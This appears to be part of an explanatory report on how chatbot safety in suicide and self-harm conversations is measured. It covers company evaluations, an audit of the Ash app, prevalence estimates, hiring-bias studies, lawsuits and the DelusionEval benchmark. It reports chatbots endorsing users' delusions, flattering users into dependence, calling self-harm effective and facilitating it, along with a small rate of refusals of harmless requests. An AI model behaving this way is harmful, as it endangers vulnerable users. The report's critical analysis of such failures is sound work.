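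OpenAI tested these changes on difficult conversations written to resemble high-risk situations:

| Setting | Gain in safe responses, suicide and self-harm | Gain in safe responses, harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

Readers can't convert these gains into failure rates without the starting rates. An increase from 40% to 60% is a relative gain of 50%, and so is an increase from 60% to 90%, but the model still fails in 40% of cases after the first and 10% after the second.

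If ChatGPT's success rate rose by half, the earlier version was failing in at least a third of the long conversations about suicide and self-harm, because a rate can't exceed 100% and so must have started at 67% or lower. If OpenAI meant a gain of 50 percentage points, the earlier version was failing in at least half. These were hard cases, so the result doesn't apply to ordinary use. OpenAI gave a similar warning about its October 2025 tests, whose error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

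#### Accuracy and privacy

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factuality. OpenAI doesn't publish the distribution of scores, which matters more here than the average. The factuality average could mean that about two thirds of the summaries scored 4 and the rest scored 5, with only minor errors. If the scale starts at 1, it could also mean that five in six were perfect and one in six was badly wrong. A false summary could make ChatGPT treat a nurse's routine question as a sign of danger, even though nothing she has written in that conversation explains its caution.

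OpenAI tested whether the notes made everyday chats worse and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. This is reassuring for most people, but the test didn't cover what happens to someone whose note is wrong.

The notes also raise a privacy question, because they may record very sensitive information. OpenAI describes them as narrow in scope, kept for a limited time, and separate from ChatGPT's general memory. But it doesn't say in its announcement how long it keeps them, or whether users can read, correct or delete them. Some people confide in a chatbot because they expect no record to remain after they close the window. If they learn that one does, they may disclose less, which would leave fewer warning signs for the notes to record. Showing users their notes would let them correct mistakes, although reading one could be upsetting.

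### Claude with and without its instructions

Anthropic publishes the best evidence on the effect of system instructions, because it tests the same models with and without the claude.ai system prompt. The tests use simulated users designed by the company's policy experts, and a conversation passes only if the model behaves appropriately throughout. A single poor reply can therefore fail a whole conversation, so a score of 58% means that 42% of conversations failed, not that 42% of replies were harmful.

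The table shows the share of conversations about suicide and self-harm that passed, as reported in the cards for Fable 5 (Anthropic, June 2026) and its successor, Fable 5.1 (Anthropic, later in 2026). Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, released to a small group of partners with fewer restrictions on subjects such as cybersecurity. The Mythos models aren't available on claude.ai.

| Model | Card | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
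|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Fable 5 | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Fable 5 | 70% (± 13) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | 54% (± 14) | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |
| Claude Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | 58% (± 14) | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Fable 5.1 | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
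| Claude Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1 | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |

On claude.ai, Fable 5's failures fell from 42% of conversations to 4%. The ranges don't overlap, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. The system instructions also made Fable 5 slightly more cautious, which seems a minor drawback compared with the drop in failures. The model refused 0.45% of harmless single requests about suicide and self-harm on claude.ai and none through the API.

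Without the instructions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview. This decline is less certain than the improvement on claude.ai because the margins of error are wide. If they are ordinary 95% intervals, a margin of 14 points implies only about 50 conversations. A test of single messages would not have revealed the problem, since both models responded safely to more than 99% of risky requests.

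Anthropic's reviewers also read the transcripts and found Mythos 5 slightly weaker overall than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. It more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, a technique that clinicians dispute and that research hasn't shown to reduce the urge. It was also more likely to apply a diagnosis, such as depression, that the user hadn't mentioned. Two older faults continued at about the same rate. Some replies supported a user's wish to avoid professional help and, most seriously, some described self-harm as an effective way to cope. But when a user insisted that nothing would ever change, Mythos 5 was better at acknowledging the feeling without agreeing.

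Before release, Anthropic rewrote the claude.ai system prompt to fix these faults. The new prompt reduced the suggested substitutes and unprompted diagnoses, and partly corrected the model's support for avoiding help. It had less effect on the model's descriptions of self-harm as effective, and Anthropic thinks it may have to address those in training.

Fable 5.1 suggested substitutes less often and was more likely to ask directly about suicidal thoughts, as clinical guidance recommends. But it still sometimes implied that self-harm works, by acknowledging that it can bring relief. It also validated some users' fears about seeking help. These remarks always came in replies that discouraged self-harm and directed the person to human support. Anthropic still considered them undesirable. It changed the system prompt again, this time telling Claude not to describe self-harm as effective even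 when the user does, but the change only partly worked.

The improvement on claude.ai therefore came mainly from the instructions, while the underlying model changed little between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic describes the mental health results of Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as comparable to those of Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two more models in November, so newer models are already replacing most of those in the table.

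### Developers who build on the bare model

An app built through the API doesn't automatically get the claude.ai system prompt. The crisis classifier and banner that Anthropic describes are also features of claude.ai. This fits Cantor and colleagues' finding that Claude's public chatbot was far more cautious than its API.

Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable safeguards. They could copy the relevant wording from its published system prompts, but many may not think to. The maker of a homework app, for example, has little reason to expect conversations about suicide, although some of the app's users will be teenagers in distress. Copied wording may also work less well alongside other instructions, such as one to stay in character as a cheerful tutor.

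An app's score relative to the bare model depends on its developer's system prompt. Good guidance might bring the app close to the claude.ai score, while an instruction to agree with users might make it worse than the bare model. Training the better behaviour into the model would protect users of all these apps, including apps whose developers never considered self-harm.

### Comparing one system card with the next

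Fable 5's score on claude.ai was 96% in its own card and 100% in the next one. Anthropic attributes such changes to routine updates to its evaluations, but doesn't specify what changed for self-harm. The difference is small, but it affects the comparison with Fable 5.1, whose 94% is two points below Fable 5's older score and six points below the newer one.

Comparisons over longer periods are less reliable. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of these longer conversations without a system prompt, and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%. None of the 2026 models in the table scored that high through the API. The published figures don't show whether Claude became worse at these conversations or the test became harder.

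As with OpenAI's cards, a new grader can also shift the scores. When Anthropic replaced the model that grades a separate test of its coding tool, it warned that results might differ from those in earlier cards. A stricter grader for self-harm conversations would lower a new model's scores relative to those its predecessor received at release.

Even scores from the same card aren't always measured the same way. In the Fable 5 card, scores for Opus and Sonnet models average results with reasoning on and off, while scores for Fable and Mythos models come only from runs with reasoning on.

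Anthropic partly solves the problem by including older models in each new card. The safest comparison is therefore within the later card, where Fable 5 scored 58% and Fable 5.1 scored 60% without the system prompt. To track progress over several years, a company could also keep one set of conversations and one grader unchanged, and publish the resulting score alongside the one from the updated test.

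## Measurements from deployed systems

Unlike a company's test conversations, which are limited to cases chosen for their difficulty, records of real conversations can show how often people talk to its chatbot about suicide and how often the replies go wrong in ordinary use. They also preserve the way people actually write, including cases that few test designers would think of. Stamatis and colleagues describe a user of the mental health app Ash who had a private code of shapes and colours for thoughts of self-harm and for how close they felt to acting on them. Ash's risk classifier missed later messages that used only the code, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and gave crisis resources.

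But outsiders can rarely see these records. A company can count only the risky conversations it detects, so it doesn't know how many it missed. The records also end when the user closes the app, so they don't show whether the user called a friend, saw a doctor or hurt themselves.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) looked for public incident reports of chatbots that encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations with American users. It found two for 2024 and about a dozen for 2025. Six of the 2025 reports concerned individual people. The rest described safety tests or general concerns, including one that drew on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Most of the reports involved physical harm or a lawsuit, so they can't show how common bad replies are.

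### How many people talk to ChatGPT about suicide

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. The second estimate has a broader definition, so the two can't be used to calculate how many such messages each person sends.

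OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million a week in February. If the share was still 0.15%, it would amount to about 1.35 million people each week. Neither the update nor OpenAI's May 2026 announcement about safety summaries gives a new estimate of the share, so the October 2025 figures seem to be the latest.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these estimates a lot, mainly because of false alarms. If p is the true share of users at risk and f is the share of other users that a detector wrongly flags, then

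share flagged = recall × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose a detector catches 80% of users at risk (its recall) and flags 0.15% of all users. If its false-alarm rate, the share of users not at risk whom it flags, is 0.01%, then the true share of users at risk is about 0.18%. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, the true share is about 0.06%. Both rates are low, but the first implies nearly three times as many people at risk as the second. OpenAI says it accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, but its announcement gives neither the recall nor the false-alarm rate.

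Estimates depend even more on how a mental health conversation is defined. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. It found that 4.90% touched on mental health, but 0.21% involved a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem.

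The higher figure is unreliable. In a validation sample, the classifier wrongly flagged about 5% of the conversations that human reviewers considered unrelated to mental health. At that rate across the whole collection, false alarms would account for nearly all of the 4.90%. The study also doesn't report suicide separately, so it can't be used to check OpenAI's estimate. People who know that their chats will become public may be less likely to confide in a chatbot.

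### A 65% reduction from an unknown rate

OpenAI estimated that replies about suicide and self-harm that didn't fully meet its standard became 65% less common in live traffic. This estimate is more relevant to ordinary users than the company's scores on difficult test conversations, but OpenAI didn't say how common such replies were before or after the change. Among 100,000 replies on these topics, a 65% fall from a rate of 20% would leave 7,000 that fell short of the standard, while the same fall from 0.2% would leave 70.

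The figure also combines minor and serious failures. Suppose that, in every 10,000 replies, 90 omitted a helpline and 10 gave dangerous information. If the omissions fell to 25 and the dangerous replies stayed at 10, the total would fall by 65%, from 100 to 35. Publishing a separate rate for each kind of failure would show whether the most serious ones had also become less common.

It is also unclear from the figure how much of the reduction came from the new model. OpenAI attributes the reduction to the model and additional safeguards together, and the people using ChatGPT may also have changed between the two measurements. A company could isolate the model's effect by randomly assigning users to the old or new version over the same weeks, with the same safeguards for both groups. Even then, neither rate would include conversations that the company's detectors missed.

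### The audit of Ash

Stamatis and colleagues' audit of Ash is more informative because it reports the number of conversations at each step. Ash has two safeguards. The first is the chatbot itself, which its developers trained partly on de-identified psychotherapy data and which should give crisis resources when it detects a risk. The second is a separate classifier that screens the user's messages. When the classifier confirms a risk, the app displays a crisis banner and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns.

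The researchers sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. They used a model judge to check each conversation four times for suicidal ideation or self-injury. Two clinical psychologists reviewed any conversation that the judge flagged but Ash's classifier had missed, and a third decided the case if they disagreed. For the December sample, the researchers used a stricter rule for review.

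| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Times the judge had to flag a conversation, out of four | 1 | 3 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, also caught by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed by psychologists | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

The classifier missed 80 confirmed cases of risk, and the chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of them. Even if all 456 conversations the classifier caught involved a real risk, it found only 85% of the 536 cases. The chatbot's own responses therefore made a large difference, which is good evidence for having two safeguards.

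All three misses concerned non-suicidal self-injury. In one, the user's last message contained an abbreviation that probably meant self-harm. In another, Ash persuaded the user to commit to contacting someone but didn't give a helpline number. In the third, Ash helped the user get through an urge to self-harm without mentioning crisis resources, which the user had received a week earlier. That user later thanked Ash in a comment.

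The audit checked whether crisis resources appeared, not whether the reply was good. As the third case shows, it can count a conversation in which Ash helped someone as a failure. It would also count a harmful reply as a success if a crisis-resource banner appeared beside it. The audit therefore can't show how often Ash encouraged self-harm.

#### What the failure rate means

Stamatis and colleagues report failure rates of 0.015% across all 20,000 conversations and 0.38% across the 800 that the judge flagged. The first is low partly because most conversations had nothing to do with self-harm. The second includes 264 conversations in which the psychologists found no risk. Excluding those raises the rate to 3 in 536, or 0.56%, and it would be higher still if some of the classifier's 456 alarms were false. In December, the stricter rule sent fewer doubtful cases to the psychologists, so the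 fall from three misses to none isn't evidence of improvement.

The researchers contrast these low rates with Ash's results on published tests. On one set of prompts about suicide and self-harm, Ash gave harmful replies 0.4% of the time, rising to 10% after a follow-up message designed to weaken its caution. The audit's much lower rates don't show that the tests exaggerate the danger, because the tests used deliberately risky prompts, measured harmful content, and ran the chatbot without its classifier. The audit measured missing crisis resources in ordinary conversations and covered both safeguards.

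The audit may also have missed some cases. Most of its authors work for Ash's maker. All the users had agreed to let researchers use their conversations, and people with the most to hide may be less likely to agree. Most importantly, nobody reviewed the 19,200 conversations that the judge didn't flag, so the estimate is a lower bound, as Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge.

Reviewing a random sample of the 19,200 unflagged conversations would help estimate how many cases were missed. If reviewers read n conversations and find no missed cases, the true rate is probably below 3/n, with about 95% confidence. Finding none in 300 conversations would still allow for up to 192 missed cases in total, while finding none in 3,000 would reduce that limit to about 19.

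Even perfect reviewers of chatbot conversations would miss people who never mention their thoughts of death or self-harm. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) studied adults who used a mental health chatbot called Sona and also answered a questionnaire that asked about such thoughts. Among 650 people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, the questionnaire triggered 234 alerts over about a month, while conversations triggered 50. The questionnaire asks about any such thoughts in the previous two weeks, so it also picks up people who aren't in immediate danger. Still, the gap suggests that many people report these thoughts when asked but don't raise them with a chatbot.

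### Whether ChatGPT's replies depend on the user's name

Real conversations can also make bias tests more realistic. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI ran a paired-identity test on requests that people had made to ChatGPT, varying the user's name to suggest different genders or races. A language model compared the replies so that researchers didn't have to read private chats.

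The overall quality of replies didn't differ by name. Differences that reflected a harmful stereotype appeared in roughly 0.1% of all cases, and in up to about 1% for some kinds of task with older models. They were most common in open-ended tasks such as writing a story. The model judge agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time on gender stereotypes, but less often on racial ones, so the results for race are less reliable. Like other tests that rely on names, the study couldn't cover sexual orientation.

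These results are from models that are now old. OpenAI has continued to use names to test for gender bias, and GPT-5.2 did about as well as GPT-5.1. But that test uses a fixed set of prompts, so it doesn't estimate how common biased replies are in real use. Hirota and colleagues' photograph experiment suggests that stories remain a weak point, since GPT-5 still wrote different ones for male and female users.

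A low average can also hide a problem that affects a small group of users. If one request in 50 is for a story and 5% of stories contain a harmful stereotype, the overall rate is only 0.1%. A parent who asks for a bedtime story every night would still get about 18 stereotyped stories a year.

### Hiring algorithms in use

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of automated hiring decisions in real use, though it doesn't involve language models. It uses records from pymetrics, a company whose software scores applicants on how they play online games. For each job, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish current employees from other players. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

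American regulators use the four-fifths rule to decide which hiring practices deserve scrutiny. They divide a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, and a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold.

The results looked worse for individual positions. About 11% of positions with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and 5% showed it against Asian applicants. An average across positions can hide adverse impact in one of them. For example, if 1,000 Black and 1,000 White people apply for each of two jobs, the software might recommend 800 Black and 700 White applicants for a sales job, and 300 Black and 400 White applicants for an engineering job. Each group receives 1,100 recommendations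 in total, so the overall ratio is 1, but the ratio for the engineering job is 0.75, which counts as adverse impact.

The affected positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. According to the paper, 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes the 25.87% figure as 26% of Black applicants.

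These differences don't prove that the software responded to race. Unlike a paired-identity test, the records cover different people, who may have played the games differently for many reasons. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove illegal discrimination. About 60% of applicants didn't report their race, and the researchers don't know whom the employers hired. Still, the differences appeared even though the games didn't ask about race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each classifier.

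Bommasani and colleagues also found that the same people tended to be rejected repeatedly. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendations. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so if the decisions were unrelated, only about 3% (0.418⁴) would have received none. The researchers attribute this to employers' reliance on a single vendor, and note that rejections in Kline and colleagues' experiment with fictitious résumés showed no such pattern. But Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants vary, and any employer would reject the weaker ones more often. The comparison therefore probably overstates the vendor's effect.

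Both findings are relevant to language models, because many employers could use the same model, and an audit that averages results across their jobs could miss bias in some of those jobs. But language models may not show gaps of the same size. The short résumé tests of recent models found little or no penalty for Black names, and nobody seems to have published comparable records from hiring tools built on these models.

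### Do safer replies lead to better outcomes?

No trial or follow-up study seems to have shown that chatbot replies with higher safety scores lead to less self-harm or fewer suicides. Most research evaluates what the chatbot wrote, on the assumption that better replies help users.

That assumption is plausible for the worst replies, since a model that supplies a method could contribute to harm. It is less plausible for referrals. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that only a minority of people call a crisis line when an online search about suicide displays one. Programmes that encourage people to seek help have improved attitudes towards seeking it but have not, on average, made people more likely to do so.

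Nepal and colleagues tested 17 chatbots with a scripted user who disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused help. Every chatbot recommended outside help at first, but some stopped recommending it after one refusal while others continued through ten. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one stopped sooner. Stopping sooner could make the chatbots less safe, or it could spare users a repeated message that they find alienating. The researchers note that nobody has tested which approach makes people more likely to seek help. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was keeping the user from getting it.

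The Sona study followed people for longer than most studies do. Clinicians tried to contact everyone who triggered an alert, usually within minutes, but reached only 31% of them in the first group and 42% in the second. Even an alert that works perfectly may therefore not lead to a conversation with a human. Of the 133 people in the second group who reported thoughts of death or self-harm at the start, 83 answered the questionnaire again after 30 days, and 45 of those no longer reported such thoughts. However, Glasner and colleagues had no comparison group, and such thoughts often come and go without treatment. The 50 people who didn't answer may also have been doing worse.

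Other evidence is more remote from the question:

- The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* includes a study in which 3% of users of the companion chatbot Replika said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. These reports deserve attention, but a survey of current users can't include anyone who died, and it can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.
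- Anthropic found that people's messages typically became more positive during conversations with Claude about personal matters. A chatbot that simply agreed with everyone might produce the same result, and mood at the end of a chat is a poor guide to how someone is a week later.
- Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone. Random assignment makes this a stronger design, but the trial compares whole products on depression, anxiety and well-being. It can't isolate the effect of a safer reply to someone who is suicidal.

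A trial that measured suicide attempts would have to be very large. If 1% of the people at risk attempted suicide during the study and a better way of replying reduced that to 0.75%, researchers would need about 22,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need only about 1,100 per group to detect a rise from 20% to 25% in the share who contact a professional or a crisis service. A company with hundreds of millions of users could recruit that many volunteers, randomly assign them to two approaches that clinicians consider safe, and ask them a few weeks later whether they had sought help.

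## Court filings, case reports and surveys of users

Court filings, doctors' case reports and surveys sometimes reveal what happened to a user after a conversation ended, which companies' records rarely do. With a complete transcript, a reader can confirm that a chatbot gave a harmful reply and see how the conversation led up to it. But a collection of such cases can't show how often this happens, because families sue over the worst outcomes, and conversations that helped don't lead to lawsuits.

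### What a single case can establish

A death that follows conversations with a chatbot doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it. Worldwide, about 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 81,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Suicide usually has several causes, and nobody can know what would have happened to a particular person without the chatbot.

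Doctors' case reports have the same limitation. In 2025 Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chat logs show that the chatbot encouraged the belief and told her she wasn't crazy. She was also taking prescription stimulants and had slept very little, and either can contribute to psychosis, so her doctors couldn't be sure how much the chatbot contributed to her illness.

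Court documents need particular care because many give only one side. A complaint contains the plaintiff's allegations. A judge who refuses to dismiss a claim has normally decided only that the law would offer a remedy if the allegations were true. A settlement ends a case without deciding who was right. No court seems to have ruled yet on whether the chatbot or hiring software in any of the cases below caused the alleged harm.

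### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT began as a homework helper and became his "confidant and therapist", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but never stopped the conversations. They also say OpenAI already used similar technology to block requests for copyrighted material. If they are right, a classifier with better recall would have made little difference, because the systems had already detected the danger and OpenAI didn't act on it.

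OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It argued that Adam had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, that he broke its terms of use, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said the complaint quoted his chats selectively. Both accounts of the chats could be partly true, because a referral to help can appear alongside harmful text, as Transluce found.

The two sides also disagree about whether a safe model should end a conversation about self-harm. Adam's parents fault OpenAI for letting the conversations continue, and their amended complaint criticises its instruction that the model shouldn't quit them. But ending the chat would risk the withdrawal that Judd and colleagues warn about, so bringing in a trained person would probably be better than either ending the chat or simply continuing it.

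The case is now part of a larger group of lawsuits against OpenAI. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By December the group had grown to 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

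The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' summary of eight of the original cases. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Three were adults, so safeguards that apply only to teenagers wouldn't have covered them.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become intensely attached to a chatbot playing a fictional character, and that the app failed to protect him when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

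Role play is a particular problem for safeguards because a chatbot that stays in character may treat a real disclosure as part of the story.

The company argued that the First Amendment barred the claims. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of them proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death. The settlement doesn't bind judges in other cases.

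### The lawsuits of 2026

Charbel Habib, from Lebanon, sued OpenAI in October 2026 over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, he says ChatGPT led Mathias to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. He also says the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, came up 32 times in three sessions. Tech Justice Law (2026), the advocacy group that filed the case, accuses OpenAI of negligence. The court hasn't yet tested these claims.

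If his father's account is right, parts of these chats may have looked like a philosophy lesson. A classifier trained on explicit statements about suicide could easily miss a conversation like that.

In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a related wrongful-death suit while the California cases continued. According to the Daily Journal, he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks a company knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI's own tests and usage estimates could therefore matter in court as evidence of what it knew.

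#### The eight state lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in state court. Their main accusation is deception (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe even though the chatbot sometimes promoted suicide, assisted with it or failed to discourage it. They also allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitation of human emotion to make users dependent, and that it collected children's data without proper consent.

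To win a consumer-protection case, a state has to show that the company misled people, but it usually doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular death. In that respect, the states' suits are easier to prove than the families' claims, but a victory would reveal less about whether ChatGPT's replies harmed anyone. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not eight independent pieces of evidence.

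The states want penalties, damages and court orders that would make OpenAI change ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has strong protections for young users, including parental controls and break reminders, and that "no system can be perfect". *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) adds that OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. These measures may well help, but they don't address the claim that OpenAI's earlier statements misled parents and other adults. The cases and a similar one that Florida filed in June are at an early stage.

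### The Workday class action

One rejected job application can't prove discrimination, so plaintiffs in bias cases need to combine evidence from many. Derek Mobley, who is Black, is over 40 and has disabilities, alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him in 80 to 100 applications to employers that used it. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that Workday denies the claims.

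In 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the plaintiff's claim that the discrimination was intentional. He continued with claims of disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended it.

Lin ruled on further claims on 22 June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, describe the results:

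- **Going forward:** claims under California's employment law, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there.
- **Going forward:** Jill Hughes's disability claim. She alleges that hiring software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave.
- **Dismissed:** FaithLinh Rowe's claim of race discrimination as an Asian American.
- **Dismissed:** a new argument that Workday is liable as an employer because it used the tools to hire its own staff.

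Mobley's earlier federal claims about race, age and disability also remain. Lin dismissed Rowe's claim and the argument about Workday's own hiring because the plaintiffs hadn't obtained permission to add them, without ruling on whether they were true. She also didn't find that Workday had discriminated against anyone. Duane Morris, the law firm where Maatman and colleagues work, notes that her decision wasn't a final ruling on the merits.

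Hughes's claim resembles a problem that Karvonen and Marks found in language models, which favoured some anonymised applicants when a college suggested their race.

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 or over to bring their age claims as a group. The plaintiffs had only a "low bar" to meet at that stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have since joined.

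In November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to reject proposed nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says in its defence that it made none of the hiring decisions, that two different companies built the three disputed features, and that each employer chooses which to use and how to configure them. A hearing on the proposed classes is due in March 2027, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

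Workday's point about configuration matters statistically as well as legally, because if its customers use the tools very differently, an average across them could miss discrimination at some employers, as it could in Bommasani and colleagues' data, and wrongly implicate others. Running matched applications, like those in the name-based experiments, through the tools under several employers' settings would provide more direct evidence.

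The disputed features search for and match applicants, and none is a chatbot. The case matters for language models mainly because it could decide whether a company that sells hiring software shares liability with the employers that use it.

### Turning chat logs into a test

Researchers can also use the records of people who report harm to test newer models. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The wider collection contains more than 390,000 messages, and nearly 90% of the chatbot messages came from GPT-4o.

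The researchers selected 589 conversation histories of up to 20 messages. For each user message, the tested model receives the real conversation up to that point and writes the next reply. A model judge scores the reply, and the researchers discard it and continue with the original conversation. Every model therefore responds to the same real messages, which avoids unrealistic simulated users. But the user can't react to the new reply, so the test can't show whether a better reply would have changed the conversation.

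The judge looks for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, expressing romantic interest, or discouraging self-harm. It matched human labels 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57, which is moderate agreement.

#### Longer conversations

Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies in conversations where the user had expressed suicidal thoughts. When the researchers included the 350 preceding messages, the failure rate rose to 41.1%.

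The comparison is imperfect because only conversations with at least 350 earlier messages could enter the longer version, and those may have been harder. But in an analysis that accounted for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, each additional 100 messages still reduced the share of GPT-5.4's replies that discouraged violence or self-harm by about four percentage points. There was no clear effect on how often the model facilitated harm.

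#### Newer models

The table shows the share of replies with each behaviour in the standard 20-message version. Each column uses a different set of conversations. The first row is for the replies users originally received.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Discouraged self-harm | Facilitated self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7% | 30.0% | 3.0% |
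| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 20.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 52.3% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.2% | 28.3% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 25.4% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 5.7% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 did far better than OpenAI's older models, but newer models weren't always better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 discouraged self-harm much less often than Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, and GPT-4.1 did so less often than GPT-4o.

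Comparing the retested models with one another is fairer than comparing them with the original chatbots, which exaggerates the progress on delusions. Moore and colleagues chose the conversations because the original chatbot had responded badly in them, so almost any second attempt would look better. Even GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, endorsed delusions in only 36.7% of its replies when retested. Some of the difference may also come from features of ChatGPT that the test left out, such as memory of earlier conversations.

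#### How far the results apply to self-harm

Two of the 16 behaviours concern self-harm, and the conversations used to measure them come from five or six people. Each model wrote roughly 200 replies in the test of facilitating self-harm, so Grok's 7% is about 14 replies. This is enough data to show that the failure happens, but far too little to estimate how often it happens among users generally.

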